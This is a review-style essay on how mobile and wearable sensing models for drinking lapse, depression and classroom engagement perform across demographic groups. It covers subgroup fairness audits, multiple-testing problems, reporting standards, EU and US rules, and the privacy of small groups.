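The closest thing to a test on older people is *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery* (Wyant, Yu and Curtin, 2026), which followed 144 people aged 21 to 72 in Madison, Wisconsin, who were trying to stay sober. It used call and text records to predict whether someone would drink the next day. Participants also reported whether each regular contact drank and supported their recovery. The AUC for new people was only 0.59, compared with 0.69 for questionnaires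 and background details collected at the start. Adding the phone records to those didn't help.

This model was new and built for a different task, so its results don't show how well DrinkSense or the Pittsburgh model would work for older people. Wyant and colleagues suggest that call and text data may work better for young adults, who may communicate more often and have less reason to delete messages about drinking. Their sample included few people over 65.

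| Study | Participants | Data | Result | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santani and colleagues, 2018 | 160 in Switzerland, aged 16–25, 47% women | Phone sensors | 76.6% accuracy | Yes, from the same cities |
| Bae and colleagues, 2017 | 30 in the US, aged 21–28 | Phone sensors | 96.6% accuracy | Not stated |
| Bae and colleagues, 2023 | 75 in Pittsburgh, aged 21–25, 71% women | Phone sensors | 95% accuracy at weekends | No |
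| Kwak and colleagues, 2026 | 206 in South Korea, aged 19–29 | Fitbit and questionnaires | AUC 0.68 | Yes, from the same panel |
| Wyant and colleagues, 2026 | 144 in Wisconsin, aged 21–72, 51% women, 87% White | Calls and texts | AUC 0.59 | Yes, from the same city |

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied drinking in a laboratory instead of relying on drinking diaries or nights out. They had 40 young adults do everyday phone tasks such as texting, searching websites and managing money, and detected blood alcohol with 81% accuracy. This approach could in principle work for someone drinking alone at home, but it would need separate testing across ages, because delayed texting was one of the signs and an older person may text slowly when sober.

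Data from outside Europe, North America and East Asia is rare. *Mobile Phone Sensor-based Nigerian Driving Dataset to Detect Alcohol-influenced Behaviours* (2025) adds recordings from Nigeria, but they cover driving rather than drinking occasions.

### Measured gaps by ethnicity, sex and income

*Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of demographic groups, though it uses self-reports instead of passive sensing. The study included 151 people from the same Wisconsin project, who answered questions about craving, stress and drinking four times a day. When tested on people it had not been trained on, the model predicted a lapse in the next 24 hours with an AUC of 0.91 and a lapse two weeks ahead with an AUC of 0.85.

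| Groups compared | AUC gap, next 24 hours | AUC gap, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 non-White or Hispanic people and 131 non-Hispanic White people | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 74 women and 77 men | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 49 people below the poverty line and 102 above it | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The model did worse for the first group in every row. The ethnic gap is the largest and the least certain. If the 20 non-White or Hispanic participants lapsed as often as everyone else, only about 11 of them had any lapses for the model to predict. The published 95% interval for the next-day gap runs from 0.06 to 0.22, but it is probably too narrow because it comes from repeated splits of the same 151 people. The gap between women and men is smaller but is estimated from far more people.

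Calculating a separate AUC for each group can also hide a skew in scores between groups. The model used income as an input, and people below the poverty line lapsed in 12% of the 24-hour periods, compared with 7% for the others. The model could therefore have raised the scores of poorer participants, including those who stayed sober.

*Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* (2025) is the protocol for a trial in which a related model will predict patients' lapses from one short daily survey and their phone's location. The trial will record participants' age, sex, ethnicity and income, so the researchers could check whether the predictions are equally accurate across groups.

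## Two existing sensing studies re-examined for harm to particular users

A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still work poorly for students whose parents never went to university, or for students in an overheated classroom. In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for finding such failures and applied it to two completed studies, one of depression among American undergraduates and one of classroom engagement among Australian teenagers. They found gaps between groups in all eight depression models. In the engagement model, they found gaps linked to room temperature and class group, but not to gender. The evidence for most of these gaps is thin. There is stronger evidence about their attempted correction, which was to tell the models which group each student belonged to. In the weaker models, this mostly created new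 gaps between the groups it was meant to even out.

### Who people are and where they use the system

Zhang and colleagues use "situated identities" for attributes that matter in a particular setting, such as being an immigrant, having a disability, or being a first-generation student (the first in the family to go to university). Such attributes can change what phone data means. *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support* (Zhang, 2025), the lead author's dissertation, describes interviews during the pandemic with students who had disabilities or mental health concerns. Several were first-generation students who looked after relatives at home. A model could mistake that care for depression, as with the new mothers who stay in to look after a baby, and a check by gender or race alone could easily miss the error.

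The framework also covers the conditions in which people use a system, such as the type of phone, the time of day or the room temperature. For example, a model trained mostly on iPhone data may work badly on Android phones. Since iPhones tend to cost more than twice as much, the errors would fall mainly on poorer users, even if the developers never considered income.

The framework has six steps:

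1. Find out who the users are, which of their circumstances matter and where they will use the system, partly by asking them.
2. Choose measures of harm, and a statistical test to separate real gaps from chance.
3. Check whether the data covers the people and situations identified in step 1.
4. Check whether the developers designed the algorithm to cope with those differences.
5. Test the whole system for harm, using both user feedback and technical corrections, and return to step 4 if there are gaps.
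6. After release, keep updating the data and the algorithm, and keep measuring.

Steps 3 to 5 resemble an ordinary test for bias, so the main additions are the steps before and after them. Zhang and colleagues scored nine papers on depression models against the steps. Six had collected suitably varied data, but none had set criteria for harm, tested for it or planned any maintenance. The maintenance criterion is harsh, because nobody had put these models into real use. The nine papers also lost marks for not consulting users, although Zhang and colleagues describe no consultation with students in their own re-examinations.

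### Eight depression models and five attributes

The first re-examination used the four years of GLOBEM data from undergraduates at one American university. The models had to identify students who scored 13 or more on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire they filled in at the end of each term. Six older algorithms had a balanced accuracy between 0.50 (chance) and 0.61. Two newer ones, "interpretable" and "personalised", reached 0.67 to 0.83. The researchers dropped a ninth algorithm because their version of it scored about 0.11 below an earlier reconstruction.

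The researchers compared students by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and first-generation status. They had also planned to check disability, but too few students reported one. For each attribute, they tested for differences in accuracy, in the share of depressed students the model missed and in the share of healthy students it wrongly flagged. They chose not to require the model to flag an equal share of students in each group, which is the goal of the disparate impact remover, because first-generation, immigrant and non-male students reported more depression in some years.

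Every algorithm had a significant gap for at least one attribute, though the newer algorithms tended to have fewer. The interpretable algorithm had one gap, found only in the 2020 data, between the share of depressed students it missed among first-generation students and the share it missed among other students.

The paper doesn't report how large any of these gaps was. Its main table lists a value between 0.01 and 0.05 for each of the 480 comparisons. According to the formula in the appendix, these values are cut-offs, not results, so they don't mean that every comparison was significant. To allow for testing five attributes at once, the researchers ranked the five P values and compared the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. The table therefore shows which attribute had the smallest P value, but not which group did worse.

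The race check is also weak evidence of how well a model works for Black students. It compares white students with all other students, about four in five of whom were Asian, so a model could fail every Black student without producing a significant gap.

### Telling the model each student's group

Zhang and colleagues added first-generation status to the interpretable algorithm's inputs to correct its gap. The 2020 gap disappeared, but a gender gap in both accuracy and false alarms appeared in the 2021 data. The paper's text also mentions harm based on sexual orientation, but its tables list no new gap for that attribute. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy after the correction, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

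This trade could also be due to chance. Testing one algorithm takes 60 comparisons, in 12 sets of five, and each set has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is fair. If the sets were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across all 12 would be 46%. One gap before the correction and one related pair afterwards is close to what a fair model would produce.

The appendix gives stronger evidence because the researchers repeated the correction there with all eight algorithms and each of the five attributes. The table gives the net change in the number of significant gaps by first-generation status after they added it.

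| Algorithms | Comparisons per measure | Accuracy | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six older algorithms | 24 | +2 | +10 | +14 |
| Interpretable | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Personalised | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interpretable algorithm, which the researchers chose as their main example, was the exception. For each of the six older algorithms, adding first-generation status increased the number of gaps in both missed cases and false alarms. The other four attributes had a similar effect on missed cases, adding three to seven gaps each.

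Zhang and colleagues emphasise that fixing one attribute can harm another, and fixing one measure can worsen another. To illustrate the second problem, suppose 60 of 100 first-generation students and 40 of 100 other students are depressed. A model that learns nothing from phone data labels everyone depressed. Once it also receives data on whether each student is first-generation, it labels all first-generation students depressed and all the others healthy.

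| | First-generation students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| **Without status:** classified correctly | 60% | 40% |
| Depressed students missed | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy students flagged | 100% | 100% |
| **With status:** classified correctly | 60% | 60% |
| Depressed students missed | 0% | 100% |
| Healthy students flagged | 100% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and the accuracy gap vanishes, but the model now misses every depressed student whose parents went to university. The older algorithms learned little from phone data, so group membership could easily dominate their predictions. The algorithm based on the 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues fits this pattern. Adding first-generation status removed an accuracy gap in one year, but created gaps in missed cases in three years and in false alarms in all four. The real effects must have been milder than in the example, and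 the paper doesn't report which group did worse.

Adding demographic details, as Adler and colleagues suggested, therefore looks risky when the phone data is weak, and checking accuracy alone could make the outcome look like an improvement.

### Twenty-three teenagers and the classroom temperature

The second re-examined study used wristbands instead of phones. For four weeks, 23 students aged 15 to 17 at a private school wore wristbands that recorded movement, heart activity, sweat and skin temperature. They also filled in 291 surveys about how engaged they were in class. The model used the wristband data and weather-station readings to predict emotional, cognitive and behavioural engagement, each scored from 1 to 5.

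Zhang and colleagues named disability, homelessness and being in a religious minority as circumstances that could affect engagement, but the original study had recorded none of them, so they could test only gender, comfort with the temperature, language and maths groups, and the course a student had just attended. They measured the model's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and reported scores. The error for emotional engagement varied with students' comfort with the temperature.

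| How the student felt | Surveys | Mean squared error | Reported minus predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 163 | 0.631 | +0.16 |
| Wanted it cooler | 77 | 0.822 | −0.14 |
| Wanted it warmer | 51 | 0.742 | −0.24 |

The typical error was about 0.8 points when students were comfortable and 0.9 when they weren't, a small difference on a five-point scale. The P value of 0.011 reported with these errors comes from a test of their direction, not their size. The model underrated the engagement of comfortable students and overrated that of uncomfortable ones, as one would expect if discomfort makes students less engaged and the model has no information about comfort. For cognitive engagement, the errors were slightly larger when students were comfortable.

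The three rows also contain many of the same people. Twenty-two of the 23 students were comfortable at least once, and 20 wanted it cooler at least once. The model therefore did worse in a particular condition rather than for a separate group of students. The 2024 paper suggests that the harm could fall on poorer people with less access to air conditioning. Zhang's dissertation is more cautious, calling the cause uncertain and mentioning illness, medication and classroom conditions as possibilities.

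The largest gap by class group was between language classes. The model underrated the emotional engagement of students in one room by 0.70 points on average, but that group had only two students. The survey counts for the four language groups also add up to 313, 22 more than the study collected, so at least one count is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of bias by gender. But with only 13 girls and 10 boys, the study could have missed a substantial gap, and the test again checked only whether predictions tended to be too high or too low. The mean squared error for behavioural engagement was 0.800 for girls and 0.674 for boys, and for cognitive engagement it was 0.711 for girls and 0.822 for boys. Nobody tested whether these differences were larger than chance would produce.

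For the correction, the researchers added each student's language group to the model of emotional engagement.

| Difference in average error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two-student language group and the largest group | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Comfortable students and those who wanted it cooler | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Surveys after English and surveys after chapel | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The language gap shrank by two-thirds and was no longer significant. The temperature gap didn't change, and the gap between courses widened slightly. The paper again doesn't report accuracy after the correction. With only two students in a group, their classroom's name nearly identifies them, so the model may have learned how engaged they usually are.

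### More attributes, more false alarms

Testing many attributes can turn up apparent gaps even where none exist. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm on average when the model treats everyone equally. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The engagement study included 45 comparisons between groups, so about two would be expected to have P values below 0.05 by chance. Six did, which suggests that some of the gaps are real, but not which ones. The researchers corrected for multiple tests in the depression study but not in this one. Applying the same correction across all 45 comparisons would leave none significant, because the smallest P value, 0.003, is above its cut-off of 0.05 / 45, or about 0.001, and the other five miss their cut-offs by more.

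Even in the depression study, the correction covered only five tests at a time. With 96 sets of five tests, about five sets would contain a false positive if all eight models were fair.

Stricter corrections make it easier to miss real gaps, and the groups were already small. Each year of GLOBEM data has about 175 students. Suppose 70 of them are depressed, and 18 of those are first-generation students. If the model misses about 30% of depressed students, the margin of error on the difference in miss rates between first-generation and other depressed students is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. As with the 21 women in the call-log study, only a very large gap would be detectable.

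Checking attributes one at a time can also miss a failure that affects a combination of them. Suppose a model is right for 60% of first-generation women, 80% of first-generation men, 80% of other women and 60% of other men, with equal numbers in each group. It is right for 70% of women, 70% of men, 70% of first-generation students and 70% of the others, so neither check shows a difference.

*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* is one of the recent works on this problem, in methods that sort people into clusters.

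According to the 2026 paper, q yes-or-no attributes produce 2^q subgroups, many of them very small. Five attributes give 32 subgroups of five or six students each in one year of GLOBEM data, and adding disability would double the number of subgroups.

Researchers can't test for a gap between groups if they didn't record who belongs to each group, such as who cares for relatives. Asking participants doesn't always solve this. Zhang notes that students underreport disabilities, and that only 17% of college students with learning disabilities use the help their institution provides, compared with 94% in high school. A study that relied on a university's list of students receiving support would miss most students with learning disabilities.

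### An imperfect check or none

An imperfect check is arguably still better than none. Before 2024, nobody had tested these eight depression models for gaps by immigration status or sexual orientation. A false alarm leads only to some extra investigation, while a real gap that nobody looks for could persist for as long as people use the model.

That reply works if researchers respond to a gap by collecting more data, but not if they treat finding no gap among 23 students as proof of fairness, or immediately correct a model because of a single significant test. Correcting the older depression models created more gaps than it removed, so correcting a model for a gap that arose by chance can do harm.

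Researchers could make such checks more informative with little extra work by choosing a few attributes in advance, publishing the size and direction of each gap with its margin of error, and seeing whether it recurs. GLOBEM is well suited to this because it has four years of data. A model that missed depression more often in immigrants than in other participants in three separate years would be a much greater concern than one that did so once.

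### Fourteen researchers and sixteen recommendations

For the 2025 dissertation, Zhang showed a draft of the framework to 14 sensing researchers from five countries and asked how they dealt with fairness in their own work. Only one, who studied algorithmic fairness, raised the subject unprompted. Some of the researchers' examples concerned culture. One researcher had found that Japanese office workers remained very productive even when their mental health was poor. Another had worked on a model that used keyboard movements to detect anger among Korean office workers, and it failed because they often typed gently even when angry.

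The interviews led to a longer version of the framework, with 16 recommendations covering the process from planning a study to releasing a system. They include piloting surveys to reduce the burden on participants, checking inferred behaviour with the participants themselves, and taking care when rescaling data, because rescaling can erase real differences between people. Another is to consider separate models for subgroups, but this needs testing case by case, since separate models did worse than a single one in the study of 5,262 app users.

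These recommendations come from researchers, not from the people whose data they collect. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the original framework still needs to be validated in practice and compared with other frameworks. The dissertation does apply some of its lessons to new models that use data from the first week of term to predict which students will get lower grades, and it evaluates them for fairness as well as accuracy.

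## What papers report about their participants and intended users

None of the nine depression papers that Zhang and colleagues scored had tested its model for harm to particular users. Such testing seems to be uncommon. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *(Un)fair devices*, searched a leading journal of mobile and wearable computing for papers that compared a system's performance between groups of people. The latest version, from 2026, covers eight years of the journal, and only about 5% of the papers made such a comparison. Even those papers often left out basic facts about the participants, such as their age.

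### Counting the papers that compared groups

Yfantidou and colleagues searched the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* (IMWUT), which also published the eight-country mood study, for papers from 2018 to 2025. Each paper had to include a device term, such as "smartphone", "wearable" or "track", in its title, abstract or keywords. It also had to include a machine-learning term, such as "classification", and a fairness term, such as "bias", "ethic" or "equal", anywhere in the text.

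This search returned 957 papers, about 58% of everything the journal published in those years. The share is high because the fairness terms match even a sentence about ethics approval. The researchers then removed 868 papers that had no measurements of a mobile or wearable system, belonged to another field, used "bias" only in a technical sense, or didn't compare performance by a sensitive attribute. The remaining 89 are 9% of the search results and 5% of the journal's papers from those years.

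The researchers defined sensitive attributes broadly, including weight, height and illness as well as age, gender, race and income, so a paper showing that a breathing monitor works less well for heavier people counts. Only 13 papers in eight years, about 15% of the 89, dealt with behaviour and emotion, the topic closest to mood and depression. Nearly a quarter dealt with health, and a few of those may also be relevant. The eight-country study appears to be one of the 89, although Yfantidou and colleagues describe it as depression screening and it was about mood.

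To check the search, the researchers read all 56 papers in one issue. Seven qualified, and the search had found all of them. This is a small test, because a search that missed a third of the qualifying papers would still find all seven about 6% of the time. But correcting for even that error would raise the journal's share only from 5% to about 8%.

Relying on one journal is a bigger limitation. For 2022, the researchers also checked five other computing journals and conferences, where 12 of 514 papers (2%) qualified, compared with 15 of 154 (10%) in IMWUT. IMWUT therefore seems to do better than similar venues, though 2022 was also a good year for IMWUT. None of the six is a medical or psychology journal, where many studies of phone data and depression appear.

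### What the 89 papers left out

Fewer than four in ten of the 89 papers gave participants' ages, fewer than two in ten gave their education, and about one in ten gave their race. More papers reported gender than any other attribute, and in those that did, women made up 31% of participants on average. Three-quarters of the papers described no attempt to correct for bias. Because only these 89 papers compared groups, the journal's other papers probably report less.

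In the papers that reported race, 89% of participants were White. This figure comes from per-paper averages of 556 White participants out of 625, so one large study could account for most of it. For example, eight papers could each have 50 participants, half of them White, and a ninth could have 5,200, 92% of them White. The average would then be 554 White participants out of 622, which is also 89%, although half the participants in a typical paper would be people of colour. The real papers may be nothing like this, but the published averages are not enough to rule it out.

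In *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), largely the same team ran the same search on MobileHCI, a conference on how people use mobile devices. It matched 90 papers from 2017 to 2022, of which 14 met modern standards of fairness reporting. The abstract gives this share as 5% in a sentence about the 90 papers, but 14 is 16% of the 90 and 5% of all 261 papers the conference published. The standard was generous, because it included exploratory comparisons between groups, some of which involved no machine learning.

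The MobileHCI papers described their participants better. Thirteen of the 14 reported gender, ten reported age and ten reported education. None reported race, so they can't support Yfantidou and colleagues' conclusion that non-White people are underrepresented in this research. Yfantidou and colleagues also describe most participants as employed, although only two papers reported employment.

The two audits differ on whether bias is more common in laboratory studies or in studies of daily life. In IMWUT, about 70% of laboratory studies and 95% of studies in daily life found some bias, and Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that controlled conditions can hide it. At MobileHCI the figures were 33% and 22%, but they come from about three laboratory studies and nine in daily life. Neither pair of figures shows how common bias is, because the audits include only papers that wrote about differences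 between groups. Researchers are more likely to write about a difference when they notice one.

Participants may be coming from more countries than before. Almost 60% of the IMWUT papers whose participants' country is known used American participants. The 2023 MobileHCI paper quotes a figure of 86% from the first version of the IMWUT review, which covered papers up to 2022. The newer papers probably account for the drop, unless the researchers changed how they counted.

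### Four levels of reporting

A paper can describe its participants in detail without comparing them, or test a model in another country without reporting participants' ages. This section therefore separates four things a paper might report.

| What the paper reports | What a reader can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Groups that are missing or very small | How well the model works for a small group |
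| Whom the system is for | A mismatch between participants and intended users | Whether the mismatch affects accuracy |
| Results by subgroup | Gaps between groups within the sample | Failures in groups that didn't take part |
| A test on a new population | A loss of accuracy somewhere else | The cause, if the phones, year and place also changed |

If a paper reports how many participants belonged to a group, readers can sometimes work out the lowest accuracy the model could have for that group. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 participants. If 11 participants are people of colour, the model could be wrong for all of them, because it makes 20 errors. If 31 are women, it must be right for at least 11 of them, or 35%. If 50 are women, it must be right for at least 30, or 60%. Overall accuracy guarantees a minimum for a group only when the group is larger than the number of errors. With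 the average proportions in the IMWUT papers, an overall accuracy of 80% guarantees very little for women and nothing for people of colour.

Eligibility rules are a poor guide to who actually took part in a study. *Digital Phenotyping in Health Research* (2026) reviewed 162 studies, most of them using wearables, and found that 61% were open to adults in general and only 6% focused on students. A study open to all adults can still attract mostly young graduates, so a table of participants is needed to tell whether these samples were as varied as they look beside the student samples common in phone studies of mood.

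When a paper names its intended users, readers can see how far its claims go beyond its sample. Several of the 26 studies of young adults, for example, recruited students but were meant for "all" users. If a paper doesn't name its intended users, readers can't tell whether the sample was suitable.

Results by subgroup can reveal unequal errors only if the groups are large enough and the measures compare people across groups as well as within them, as the analysis of 650 Americans did. A test on a new population can reveal failures that no analysis of the original sample could. Papers need to describe both populations, because otherwise readers can't tell from a drop in accuracy which users the model might fail.

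### One paper at each level

The 2026 study of mood and stress by Phanord and colleagues describes its participants more openly than most. It reports the 24 students' age, sex, gender, race, ethnicity, family income and parents' education, though the percentages for sex are muddled. Fourteen of the students had a parent with a graduate or professional degree. The students came from a larger study that excluded people with a history of psychotic disorders, severe substance use disorders or eating disorders. These details let a reader see which kinds of people are missing.

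Phanord and colleagues present phone data as a way of monitoring depression, but they predicted daily ratings of mood and stress in students who had not been recruited for depression. They don't specify whether the student, a clinician or a university would use such a system. The abstract includes the term "emerging adults" and the age range, but not the fact that all the participants were students at one university with iPhones. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily assume the results apply to young workers with Android phones.

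The paper reports no results by subgroup because the researchers judged, correctly, that a sample of 16 men and eight women was too small to analyse by gender. They add that gender may explain some of the differences between participants, but their personalised model couldn't have tested this. A model given only each participant's identity explained 17 to 50% of the variation in ratings, and adding phone data left that range almost unchanged. If women reported more stress than men, the model would have learned each woman's usual rating.

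The researchers did not test the general model on a new population, but they did first test it on held-out students at the same university, as they should have. It failed there, so trying it on older adults or in another city would have told them little.

### What reporting guidance asks for

Several guidelines cover parts of this reporting. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they collected it, whom it covers and what it shouldn't be used for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which are short documents that state a model's intended uses and users and give its performance for each group and for combinations of groups.

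The main standard for medical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that applies to both traditional statistics and machine learning (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). It replaced a 2015 version. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health datasets that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to.

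| | TRIPOD+AI | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Participants' characteristics, including demographics and missing data | Groups in the dataset, known missing groups, and how the curators defined them |
| Whom it is for | Target population, purpose and intended users | The dataset's purpose and any uses to avoid |
| Results by subgroup | Performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups | Testing of performance across groups by those who use the data |
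| A new population | Differences between the development and test data | Limits on where the data applies |

Researchers following TRIPOD+AI should also describe known health inequalities and report whether they checked data quality in the same way for every group. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to build or test a model, so a researcher can complete it without trying the model on a new population. The separate checklist for abstracts includes the target population, eligibility criteria and setting, but not results by subgroup.

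Researchers don't always follow published reporting checklists. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* assessed nine studies that used language models to read breast cancer reports. One study fully reported how it had dealt with fairness, and six didn't mention it. Fairness was among the most poorly reported items, though the sample is very small and from a different field.

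Guidance written for phones and wearables mostly addresses problems other than bias. *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* gives researchers a form for recording their decisions before they analyse the data. Recording these decisions could also help with bias, since data-quality rules affect who remains in the sample. Phanord and colleagues registered their plan after collecting the data but before analysing it. For wearable biosensors, *AI-Ready Multimodal Wearable Biosensors Beyond Glucose* recommends combining TRIPOD+AI with STARD-AI, a standard for diagnostic tests that covers bias and fairness.

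The IMWUT review by Yfantidou and colleagues ends with 14 recommendations, including that researchers publish protected attributes with their datasets, check whether missing values cluster in particular groups, and report fairness again with each new version of a model. They also suggest making data statements mandatory, so that authors would have to describe their participants to publish. A requirement would probably change more than further voluntary recommendations.

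For phone studies, a statement of this kind would need to give the type of phone, whether it was loaned, how many hours of data each group supplied, who worked nights, and how many people each data-quality rule removed. A medical checklist might not cover these details, and papers often omit them now. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, which covers 65 phone-only studies, found incomplete descriptions of sensors and little information on sampling rates or missing data.

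### What the law requires in late 2026

In the European Union, software meant to diagnose or monitor an illness is generally a medical device, so its maker must state which patients it is for and support its claims with clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including a duty to use training and test data that sufficiently represents the people the system is for. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. In the United States, software meant to diagnose or treat a disease is also generally a medical device, and its maker must specify the intended patients. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI devices that recommended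 reporting performance by subgroup, but FDA guidance isn't binding. Neither the EU nor the United States sets a maximum gap in performance between groups. Apps that promise only general wellness can often avoid device review, and the AI Act exempts systems built solely for research, so most of the models in the published studies face none of these requirements.

### Privacy of small groups

Describing participants in detail can compromise their privacy. Phanord and colleagues' sample included one Asian student, so a row of results for Asian students would describe a single person. Leaving the row out may not protect that student. If a paper reported an average sadness rating of 16 for all 24 students and 15 for the 23 who weren't Asian, classmates who knew who had taken part could work out that the remaining student's average was 24 × 16 − 23 × 15 = 39. Phanord and colleagues withheld their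 dataset because the participants hadn't agreed to share it and some of the data could identify them.

Protecting privacy usually doesn't conflict with publishing useful results, because a group too small to describe safely is also too small to show whether a model works for it. Researchers can report that one participant was Asian and give no result for that group. Alderman and colleagues advise providing totals instead of individual records where the records could identify or endanger people, for example by revealing their sexual orientation in a country that punishes people for it.

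Combining small groups protects participants' privacy but can hide a model's failure for one of those groups, as the GLOBEM check by race could have done for Black students. A paper that combines groups should at least list which ones it combined and how many people were in each.

The conflict between protecting privacy and testing for bias is sharper for the raw data. A few weeks of location data combined with age, ethnicity and occupation could identify many people, but outsiders can't look for bias without those personal details. The original team could keep the data and run other researchers' subgroup tests on it. Leaving out demographic labels protects participants less than it seems to, because models can infer some demographic characteristics from heart rate and step data, as Yfantidou and colleagues point out.

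Privacy can't explain most of the omissions of participant details. Reporting the average age of 50 participants doesn't identify any of them, yet most of the 89 papers didn't report it. Only six of the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed described how they had anonymised their data, and more would probably have done so if privacy were the main reason for leaving details out.

### Categories that change between countries

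Differences between countries make it harder to require a standard list of demographic groups. "Hispanic" is a useful category in an American study but nearly meaningless in a Mongolian one. Alderman and colleagues note that caste or tribe may matter more than race in some countries. *Scoping review of wearable device data evaluated in clinical studies* (2026) covered 147 studies but couldn't combine their race and ethnicity data because the categories varied so much.

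*The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (2026), which reviews tests of wearables that measure the pulse with light, found that most studies didn't explain how they assessed sex, so it was often unclear whether they meant sex or gender.

These difficulties don't justify leaving the information out. Researchers can use the categories that matter locally, explain why they chose them, and keep the original answers alongside any merged groups, as Alderman and colleagues recommend. The results would be hard to pool across countries but would still help anyone planning to use the model in the country where the study took place. Some attributes, such as age in years and night work, mean the same in Lausanne and Ulaanbaatar, and night work may affect phone data more directly than ethnicity does.

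### Cost

The four levels require very different amounts of work. Describing the participants takes a few extra questions at sign-up, and naming the intended users takes a sentence. Reporting results by subgroup can require several hundred people per group, far more than most of these studies can recruit. Testing on a new population usually requires another study.

Cost is therefore a good reason for a pilot study with 24 people to report no subgroup results, but not to omit the participants' ages. It becomes a weaker reason as a project grows, because a team that collects data from thousands of people, or wants clinics to use its model, can afford to compare groups.

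Sharing data can make it easier to test models on people outside the original study. Thirteen of the 42 studies in Shen and colleagues' review provided open datasets, so a team with a new model may be able to test it on another study's participants if the phones recorded similar things. Yfantidou and colleagues also suggest generating artificial data for groups that a small study can't recruit, but warn that the methods are experimental. This seems particularly risky for phone data. If the software that generates the data was built without records from depressed people over 70, its output for them may reflect the habits of younger people, when the test was meant to check whether the model works for the older group.

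### Limitations paragraphs

Many papers discuss their narrow samples in a paragraph near the end. Phanord and colleagues list as limitations a student sample, one type of phone, limited diversity and the small number of women and men, and call for future work with other samples. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (2026) reports similar limitations for a much larger and more diverse group. All its participants came from one health system and university in coastal Southern California, all used iPhones, and the researchers didn't try to recruit across income levels.

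Such paragraphs are useful. The Californian one explains that mild seasons may limit how well the results apply to physical activity elsewhere, which is specific enough to test. It also rules out a concern about loaned iPhones, since only about 2% of participants used one. Under TRIPOD+AI, papers should report this kind of detail, including how each limitation affects bias and generalisability.

Statements of limitations become a problem when they replace a test the researchers could have run, or when the researchers ignore them in the rest of the paper. A paper can call for more diverse samples without anyone collecting them, and later studies can repeat the call. Researchers who can't run a wider test can still narrow their claims, ideally in the title and abstract. The title "Predicting mood in iPhone-owning students at one university" would make it clearer whom the results cover than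 a title about emerging adults.
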